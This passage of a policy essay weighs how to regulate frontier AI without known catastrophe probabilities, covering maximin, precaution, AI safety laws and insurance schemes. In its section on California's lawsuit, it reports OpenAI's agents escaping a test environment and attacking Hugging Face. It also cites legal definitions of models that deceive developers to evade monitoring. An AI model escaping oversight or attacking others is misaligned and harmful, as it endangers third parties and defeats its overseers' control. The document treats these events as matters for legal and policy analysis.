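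Many economists object that only infinitely risk-averse people would follow maximin. For example, maximin would reject an option that almost guarantees a wonderful life but carries a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible one, in favour of an option that guarantees a life somewhere between very bad and just short of terrible. That seems absurd. Sunstein rejects this objection because the example supplies probabilities, and he defends maximin only where there are none. But he concedes that the objection could hold under bounded uncertainty, if every probability in the range is small. This concession matters for AI if the evidence supports a range for the probability of catastrophe like 0.01 to 1 per cent.

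He also rejects the objection that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist, for the reasons discussed earlier. He largely accepts that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, which he thinks limits the argument for maximin to exotic cases.

### When the payoffs are enough

To decide whether to follow maximin in such a case, Sunstein would ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what the regulator loses by avoiding the worst case. A regulator may be able to answer both questions without probabilities.

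Suppose that allowing a new technology, rather than banning it, would bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin recommends a ban. Sunstein would probably allow the technology, because society can easily absorb a $10 million loss and a ban would give up the chance of gaining $2 billion. If the possible gain were $10 million and the possible loss $2 billion, the same reasoning would favour a ban. In *Freerolls and binds*, Duke and Sunstein (2022) suggest that policymakers borrow from poker the idea of a freeroll, a bet that a player might win but can't lose. A negative freeroll, with something to lose and nothing to gain, is the clearest case for precaution.

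This reasoning requires the regulator to know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not just which is worse. The regulator also has to consider other dangers. A government that spent heavily on every catastrophe with unknown odds might have nothing left for a very bad but not catastrophic event with a 90 per cent chance of happening.

For AI, the possible costs and benefits are both enormous. Sunstein describes a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anywhere from nothing to $900 billion or more, and accepts that break-even analysis can't settle such a case. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive in some circumstances, and warns that "miracles" may be the mirror image of worst cases. Maximin's result also depends on which disasters the regulator lists. Suppose the model delayed by the testing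 rule would have stopped a $5 trillion pandemic. The worst case is then a loss of $5.01 trillion with the testing rule and $5 trillion without it, so maximin now favors releasing the model.

Sunstein concludes that no simple rule works in the hardest cases and somebody has to use judgment. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe with unknown odds when waiting would be imprudent. If we end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". He takes the downsides of precaution more seriously in the rest of his argument. He himself notes that nuclear power and genetically modified crops now look badly out of date as examples for maximin, which is how earlier writers used them.

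### The case for waiting and monitoring

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, models the regulator's choice as a set of traffic lights. The regulator sees an imperfect test result and can make two mistakes, restricting a safe model or permitting a dangerous one. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *F* the extra cost of restricting a safe model, and *M* the extra cost of permitting a dangerous one. The regulator calculates

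*R* = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*F*/*M*].

The regulator should restrict the model if the test result is at least *R* times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. In the testing example, *F* is $10 billion and *M* is $4.99 trillion. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, *R* is about 2, so the regulator needs some evidence of danger before it restricts the model. If *p* is 1 per cent, *R* is about 0.2, so it should restrict the model unless the evidence of safety is fairly strong. The regulator should restrict the model at once when *R* is close to zero (red), permit it at once when *R* is very large (green), and wait and monitor in between (amber).

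In the decision model, waiting makes sense only if tests are informative. If they reveal nothing, the regulator loses this middle option and should restrict the AI model whenever *R* is below 1, which here means whenever *p* is above the break-even point of 0.2 per cent. Kaivanto suggests that this is also why people who don't trust the science tend to split into two camps, one that wants to stop AI development and one that wants to remove every restriction.

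Regulators can keep the light at amber by limiting how much damage a trial could do. They do this in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that usually lasts about six months. Britain's medicines regulator, for example, set one up for AI medical devices in 2024. But Kaivanto thinks sandboxes don't suit general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses, so nobody can estimate *F* and *M*. This is the best objection to waiting and monitoring, because people fear those models most. The approach also needs *p*, and Kaivanto accepts that opposing interest groups would dispute the inputs.

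### The case for strong early precaution

Supporters of early restrictions argue that by the time the evidence is conclusive, it may be too late to act. Kaivanto explains that precautionary principles differ in how much they require. Under the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. The strictest version would forbid an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, a standard that probably no frontier model could meet.

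In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *The right way to regulate AI*, in the Oman Observer, treats the letter as an application of the precautionary principle and notes that no discernible pause followed.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a better reason for precaution than missing probabilities is that we should pay more attention to worse outcomes, even when we know the odds exactly. On that view, someone could support the testing rule at a known chance of 0.1 per cent, below the break-even point, because a $5 trillion loss matters more than 5,000 separate losses of $1 billion. Better forecasts wouldn't settle a disagreement about how much extra weight to give the worst case.

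Critics answer that strict regulation can also cause great harm. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, blame the overregulation of nuclear power for air pollution deaths that cleaner energy could have prevented. They accept that even a small chance of an infinite loss, such as extinction, would outweigh a large finite benefit. But they argue that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that restrictions in democracies might leave the most dangerous research to authoritarian states. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* points out that people tend to overestimate small risks once they attract attention, so public fear is also an unreliable guide.

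This objection is strongest against a ban, or against restrictions in only one country. It is much weaker against a short safety test, which would not stop research or give a rival much of a lead.

### The case for building capacity first

Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare governments to regulate well later. They want developers to report on their models, employees to have legal protection when they reveal dangers, and governments to hire experts and test models themselves. They also favour rules that take effect only after a specified event. For example, the six-month testing rule might apply only after a model showed that it could guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

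Preparation is valuable because governments can't build expertise quickly. Suppose new evidence shows that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent. The testing rule would then have a net benefit of $40 billion a year, and a government that needed three years to hire staff and design tests would forgo $120 billion. If preparation costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a discovery is above about 0.8 per cent. Winter and Bullock go further, arguing that governments should spend almost without limit, even on measures with a 95 per cent chance of being useless.

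They consider the objection that regulators with new powers will be tempted to use them too soon or abuse them. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that collecting information and hiring experts gives a government little power to abuse. This reply is persuasive for most of their proposals.

The government must still decide when to stop preparing and start restricting, which is harder. A trigger such as "the model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen" lets it act without first estimating the yearly chance of an attack. But whoever chooses the trigger must first judge how much danger to tolerate, and a catastrophe might come from a capability that no trigger covers. Winter and Bullock would wait to restrict AI partly because most new technologies have been beneficial in the long run. They admit this is only a rough heuristic, and someone who expects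 AI to be an exception has little reason to follow it.

### What a regulator can justify to firms

As in negligence cases, not knowing the probability of harm is a poor reason to refuse cheap precautions. A test that cost $50 million a year and caught only one dangerous model in ten would still break even if the probability of catastrophe were 0.01 per cent, the bottom of the range used here. A developer that objected would have to show that the test hardly works, or that the danger is far smaller than the evidence suggests.

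By contrast, two careful regulators with the same evidence could disagree about the $10 billion rule because one gives more weight to the worst case or expects less benefit from new models. A developer could challenge the estimated cost, or show that a two-month test finds the same dangers, but neither the developer nor the public could prove that either regulator had the odds wrong. Firms should therefore expect costly requirements to change when governments do, even if nobody learns anything new about the danger.

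The burden of proof may then decide the outcome, because neither developers nor the regulator could show whether the yearly chance is above or below the 0.2 per cent break-even point. Developers would have to accept the test if they had to show that the chance was below that point, but the models would go on sale without the test if the regulator had to show that it was above.

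## What do AI laws require of firms without a probability?

Aviation and nuclear regulators can partly avoid this dispute over proof, because they can set a numerical limit and engineers can estimate whether a design meets it. AI laws contain no such limit and mostly require firms to publish plans, report accidents and keep their own promises. A state's lawyers can check whether firms have done these things without knowing the odds of a catastrophe.

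### Numerical limits for aircraft and reactors

Under European and American guidance for large passenger aircraft, a system failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. The authorities derived this figure from accident records:

1. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours.
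3. The authorities assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, so each may happen at most once in a billion hours.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of its parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft has two independent pumps, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

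This method doesn't work for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. The authorities therefore don't ask for a failure rate for flight software. They accept the DO-178C standard, which requires developers to review and test code more thoroughly the worse the effects of its failure would be. So even aviation relies on a required process when engineers can't estimate a probability. A frontier model is even harder to assess, since nobody wrote its behaviour line by line and reviewers can't read it as they read flight software.

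Nuclear regulators commonly aim for at most one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, long enough for a rough check. In that time, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged five cores, or about one per 4,000 years. That rate is worse than the target, though all five reactors were older designs. The American regulator treats its numerical safety goals as guides for writing rules, so a plant doesn't break the law just by missing one.

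In 2001, Britain's safety regulator proposed treating the risk of a major industrial accident that killed 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's AI law also uses a figure of 50 people, but sets no frequency.

### Proposed limits for frontier AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how a similar limit might work for AI. A firm might promise, for example, that its model won't raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain size by more than a stated number of percentage points. The paper presents such limits as more principled than the capability thresholds that developers use now. Unlike a threshold such as "can guide a beginner through making a pathogen", a numerical limit specifies how much danger the firm thinks acceptable and lets it compare spending on different dangers.

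They object mainly that nobody can estimate the risk reliably enough. They therefore recommend that firms use numerical risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and then base release decisions mainly on those thresholds. They think regulators should eventually set the limits, because the public bears much of the danger. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, but each company could choose its own thresholds and did not have to express them as numbers.

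A rough estimate is sometimes enough to apply a limit. In the two versions of GovAI's bioterrorism estimate, AI raised the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.85 and 0.5 percentage points, both far above the British limit of 0.02 per cent a year. But that limit is for a single industrial site, while GovAI's estimates cover every potential attacker and assume a particular improvement in AI. A legislature would have to decide how much of the total risk each developer may cause, and developers would probably offer lower estimates of their own.

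The physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 2025 that AI firms calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system. He compared this with Arthur Compton's estimate of the chance that the first nuclear test would set off a runaway reaction. Compton could rely on well-tested physics, but Tegmark's figure of about 90 per cent depends on assumptions about how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. A firm with more optimistic assumptions could report a much lower number.

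### The laws in December 2026

Three American states and the European Union have laws aimed at catastrophic or similarly large risks from frontier models.

| Law | Start | Words in place of a probability | Who enforces it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
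| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The same | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Reasonably foreseeable" effects, and "acceptable" risk in its code of practice | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with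 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material". If courts borrowed the meaning of "material" from investor law, where both the probability and the size of an event matter, even a small chance of a mass killing might count. But this rarely decides whether a firm has broken the law, because a large developer must do the following however dangerous its models are:

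- publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

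The developer chooses the thresholds in its framework. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and lets them sue if the firm retaliates.

New York first passed a stricter law. The original text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation, and penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

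Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this text. The new version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and does not ban unreasonably risky models. Its rules on incidents are stricter than California's, requiring firms to report them within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to collect the reports. Enforcement now begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

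The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the original New York standard as narrower than California's, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The bill applied this condition only when another person used the model to do harm. The condition could still have left a serious gap, because a terrorist attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 may be foreseeable, but few people would call it probable.

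The missing probability doesn't fully explain why New York dropped its ban, because its legislature had been willing to pass one without a number. California's legislature had also passed a similar ban in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* recounts, Newsom then convened the working group whose recommendations led to SB 53. New York also cut its penalties by 90%, though not knowing the odds of a catastrophe is no reason to fine a firm less for hiding an incident. New York Law Journal (2025) reported that New York's governor had pressed for lower penalties, and it described the remaining stakes as "modest".

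Illinois added a yearly outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the main difference from the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents. It must report whether the firm has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including the firm's own framework, and assess the firm's internal controls. The firm must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required yearly audits, but the final law left them out. The draft required them only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State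 Assembly analysis.

### Europe's "acceptable" risk

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but its threshold for "systemic risk" does not depend on a probability estimate. The Act assumes that a general-purpose model poses such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The model's developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

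A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must examine four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may express the result in words, as a score or as a range. They must then define levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and explain which levels are acceptable. They may go ahead only if the model's risks are acceptable.

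Of the four laws, the European one comes closest to limiting danger itself. The developer makes the first judgement, but the Commission can evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the firm to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The "concern" test lets the Commission act on good evidence of danger without estimating a probability, though a developer could still dispute whether the evidence is good enough.

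European penalties can be far larger than American ones. American fines are around $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The largest European fine, 3 per cent of a year's revenue, would be about $2 billion at that rate, slightly more than the $1.7 billion that a month's delay was assumed to cost the company. A developer that cared only about money might pay an American fine to release a model a month early, but it would have to take the largest European fine seriously.

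### What would count as a violation?

Most duties in these laws concern the steps a firm takes to manage danger, while a few concern how much danger remains.

| Violation | Where it applies | What the enforcer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish a framework or model report | All three states | The document is missing or incomplete |
| Failing to report a serious incident | All four laws | The incident met the legal definition, and the firm did not report it in time |
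| Failing to test | The EU directly, and the states if the firm's framework promises tests | The firm has no adequate test results |
| Breaking the firm's own framework | All three states, and the EU code for its signatories | The firm promised something and did not do it |
| Failing to get an audit | Illinois | No qualified auditor examined the firm |
| Creating too much risk | New York's repealed text, and to some extent the EU | The danger was unreasonable or unacceptable |

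Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model helps beginners make a pathogen. If beginners can complete more than three of ten stages with the model's help, the developer will withhold the model until its filters block 99 per cent of trial requests. A rival then announces a release date, and the developer releases its model without waiting for the laboratory.

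This firm would have broken the law even if the model turned out to be harmless, so California could fine it now. The state's lawyers would need the framework, the release date and the laboratory's records, but no expert would have to estimate the chance of an epidemic.

Now suppose the developer waits, and the laboratory finds that beginners can complete two stages. The firm releases the model, as its framework allows. The Attorney General's experts think even this much help makes an epidemic far too likely, but SB 53 gives the state no way to punish the firm for choosing a lax threshold. Under New York's original ban, the state could have argued that the risk was unreasonable. But the firm's experts could have given much lower odds, and neither side could have proved the other wrong.

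As in a negligence case, an outcome duty would still be useful against a firm that skipped a cheap precaution, such as filters, but it would be hard to enforce if the only precaution left was to withhold a valuable model.

### California's case against OpenAI

The first major case to test these ideas relies mainly on older laws. In August 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

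The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

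The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. But the older laws suit the state's aims better. SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer breaches its duties, and California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

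SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Under that law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An incident without casualties or enormous damage counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the attack met those conditions. New York's repealed text would have covered the attack more easily, because it required firms to report a critical failure of technical controls if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm.

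Bonta's case involves both kinds of duty. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests, and a court can check this against the company's records. The nuisance claim is closer to an outcome duty, because the court must decide whether the testing endangered the public. The state doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because it can point to an actual escape. The state would have a much harder case against a firm with equally weak controls whose agents had not yet escaped.

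### Howell's objection to risk management

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that laws like these start from the wrong idea. Her report, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, runs roughly as follows:

1. Risk management grew up around computer systems that engineers could specify precisely, and it presumes that they know what can go wrong.
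2. Generative AI keeps changing, produces endlessly varied output, and interacts with human institutions that nobody fully understands.
3. Some harmful outcomes therefore can't be known in advance, and no risk-management rule can prevent them.
4. Some harm is inevitable while society learns, so governments should prefer rules for particular uses and concentrate on ways to make good the harm afterwards, perhaps through insurance.

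The third step is correct for ignorance, because a firm can't design a test for a harm that nobody has imagined. But the argument doesn't apply to most of the dangers in these laws. The three states name weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control, so developers can prepare for these dangers without knowing the odds, for example by securing their test environments.

Howell's alternative is also weakest for catastrophes. Insurers already offer frontier developers far less cover than a catastrophe would require, and compensation does nothing for people who have died. The rules she prefers, which govern particular uses, are better suited to a chatbot that gives medical advice than to a general-purpose model.

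### Can required reports supply the missing knowledge?

Defenders of process duties can reply that such duties help uncover dangers nobody foresaw. Developers report incidents, employees report concerns, and outside testers find abilities that the firm missed. Tran explains that regulatory sandboxes can also reveal risks that audits miss. But Tran agrees with Howell that prevention alone isn't enough, and wants more attention to what happens after harm occurs.

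The state laws will probably produce less knowledge than they could. California will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027, and New York will follow in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. The statutes also don't require firms to report how often they ran the systems involved. According to CBS News, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". If those incidents came from 80,000 test runs, about 1 run in 1,000 went wrong, compared with about 1 in a million if they came from 80 million. Without the number of runs, a forecaster can't turn the count into a rate, and an insurer can't compare one developer with another.

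Process duties may also reward paperwork. A firm that promises demanding tests risks a fine if it misses one, so it has a reason to promise only to "consider appropriate testing", which it can hardly fail to do. Firms can also weaken promises they have already made. California requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but doesn't require anyone to approve the change.

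In other industries, this can be deadly. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case, a written argument that the aircraft was acceptably safe. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers. He thought the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

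Audits are partly meant to prevent this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from making firms describe their processes to making them show that the processes work. An Illinois auditor could discover that a developer never ran a promised test. But the statute doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the test was demanding enough or whether the remaining danger is acceptable. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

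A legislature could require better tests without knowing the odds of a catastrophe. It could list dangers that every framework must cover, as the European code does, and set minimum tests for each. For example, it could require a developer to show that outside experts had spent at least 1,000 hours trying to get past its filters. A firm could no longer pass its audit by promising almost nothing, but the legislature would have to revise the list as models and methods of attack changed.

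## Can a catastrophe that nobody can price still be covered?

A developer that passes every required test could still cause a catastrophe, and none of these laws sets aside money for the victims. The United States has faced similar problems. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only a small part of the cost of a nuclear accident, and many stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Nobody could establish the odds of either disaster, but Congress still created schemes to share the cost. Both schemes collect much of the money after a disaster, when people know how much is needed.

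### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065, divides the cost of an accident between insurers and reactor operators. These are the amounts for a large power reactor in 2026:

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, in return for a yearly premium from the operator | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | The operators of all large American reactors, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total |
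| Anything above that | Nobody in advance: the operators owe nothing more, and Congress promises to consider further help for victims | No set amount |

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million. The operators of the country's 95 or so large reactors share the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor, paid in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. Insurers need some estimate of the odds to set their premium, but the operators' pool can work without one because operators pay into it only after an accident. If the damage were $100 billion, the insurance and the pool would both run out, leaving about $84 billion unpaid.

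The scheme does little to reward careful operators directly. In the example, the operator that caused the accident pays the same $100 million per reactor as everyone else, though it also loses its plant. The original Act had a similar weakness. The government promised up to $500 million on top of the private insurance and charged operators a fee for it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that this fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator couldn't lower it by taking more care.

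Nuclear operators who must pay for each other's accidents have a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. In his paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout describes how a utility once ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. Insurers also send their own engineers to inspect plants.

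Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, partly credits insurers for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants. Federal regulation also became much stricter after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed.

### Terrorism

The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers then withdrew terrorism cover or made it very expensive, and construction projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without it. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer this cover to businesses, and in return the government shares the largest losses. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack as terrorism and insurers' combined losses exceed $200 million.

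Suppose an insurer collected $1 billion in premiums last year on the kinds of policy the programme covers, and an attack leads to $2 billion in claims.

1. The insurer pays the first $200 million, because its deductible is 20 per cent of those premiums.
2. The government pays 80 per cent of the remaining $1.8 billion, which is $1.44 billion.
3. The insurer pays the other $360 million, so its total is $560 million.

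The programme is capped at $100 billion of insured losses a year across the whole industry. The government charges nothing in advance. After all but the largest attacks, it must recover money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, including those of businesses the attack didn't affect.

The free federal share makes cover cheaper, so the owner of a prominent building has less reason to pay for barriers or guards. According to CSIS, the AIUC report that estimated insurers' silent AI cover warns that the programme works in practice as a subsidy, and cites evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. The harm is probably limited, because terrorists create the danger and building owners can do only so much about it. AI developers create the danger themselves, so free cover could do more damage. A scheme can charge in advance even without reliable odds. Britain's Pool Re, founded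 in 1993 after a series of IRA bombings, collects premiums from insurers.

The American terrorism insurance programme might already cover some AI disasters, since it applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. A business that terrorists attacked with an AI model's help could claim for its losses if its policy covered them. The same damage would not qualify if a model escaped and caused it on its own, because the law requires that the act be committed by a person trying to coerce the public or the government.

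### Compulsory insurance for developers

Trout's first proposal borrows heavily from the nuclear scheme. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims could claim only from the developer, not from businesses that used its model. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to buy insurance.

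A firm can never pay more than it has, so a cap on its liability need not make it more careless. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay by themselves, so that insurance would increase the money available to victims. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less. Compulsory insurance would turn an uncertain future loss into a definite yearly bill, which even an overconfident founder would notice. It would also keep careful firms from dropping out and leaving the insurer with only the careless ones.

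However, a law can't create the capital. At the 8 per cent capital cost assumed earlier, keeping $200 billion ready would cost $16 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In his later work on regulation by insurance, Trout recommends a requirement that covers only catastrophic risks at a few large developers. He prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would not let a developer insure itself through a subsidiary. A mutual could inspect its members and pay for safety research that benefits them all. But most of its capital would probably come from those members, and one AI catastrophe could leave several of them short of money at once.

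### Would insurers make developers safer?

The case for compulsory insurance rests partly on the hope that insurers would act as private regulators. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that they would. According to CSIS's summary of their 2025 study of cyber insurance, insurers competed by lowering prices and widening cover, asked for few precautions, and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

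Trout accepts some of this. He notes that after a cyberattack, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. The customer then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout proposes strict liability, which holds a firm liable whether or not it was negligent and so removes this reason for hiding the findings. He cites the laws of the 1910s that made American employers liable for workplace injuries. Insurers' safety engineers then went to work in factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945.

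He also argues that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and most require precautions such as a second step at login. Even an insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones can charge more to firms that do more of a dangerous activity. That would slow the whole industry down, but it wouldn't reward a developer for being more careful than its rivals.

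Cyber insurers and factory inspectors could learn from thousands of claims, but for catastrophes, Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. He reports that insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once every 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one every 20,000, and he says the insurers were within the right order of magnitude. Whether they were depends on what counts as a serious incident. If it means a damaged core, the worldwide record described earlier is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, so the insurers' estimated rate was ten times too high and the government's was five times too low. An insurer that overestimates a danger at least stays solvent, but the comparison is weak evidence that insurers are good at judging rare disasters.

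Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts seem well founded where many insurers compete to sell ordinary AI cover, because an insurer that demands costly precautions may lose customers to one that doesn't. Their doubts apply less to a single insurer that sells compulsory cover. Even so, they and Trout agree that the market needs better data on incidents, and Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require firms to provide it. CSIS also proposes licensing independent bodies to verify AI systems for insurers, an idea developed by the nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS research.

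### A fee based on what experts believe

For losses too large for any insurer to cover, Trout proposes that the government become the insurer of last resort. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm different disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability of each disaster in a regular survey.

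The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share).

Suppose everyone predicts that 20 per cent of experts will put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, but 30 per cent do. Those 30 per cent score ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and the rest score ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. Higher scores earn more money. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so an expert who believes the danger is high will usually expect this view to be more common than others predict. She should therefore expect an honest answer to score best, but only if she thinks that most of the others are honest too.

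Developers have an obvious reason to give low estimates, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, surveying far more independent experts than developers, and fining anyone who colludes.

These measures may reveal what experts believe, but not whether they are right. If the fee were the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm, it would depend heavily on whom the government asked. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert thought an AI catastrophe was six times as likely as the median superforecaster did, so a fee based on the expert's estimate would be six times as high.

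Trout's fee could also repeat the fault he finds in the nuclear fee. He recommends basing it on the computing power used in training, and his sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. A developer could lower such a fee by using less computing power, but making the model safer would do little to lower it. He also mentions individual fees for each developer, but these would reward care only if the survey covered each developer's precautions.

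Some of the fees would pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)<sup>2</sup> = $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the project would receive only $4 million.

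Trout acknowledges that no government could compensate anyone after human extinction. For that danger, the fee is effectively a tax on creating risk, and it could still encourage developers to take care.

### Writing the disasters first

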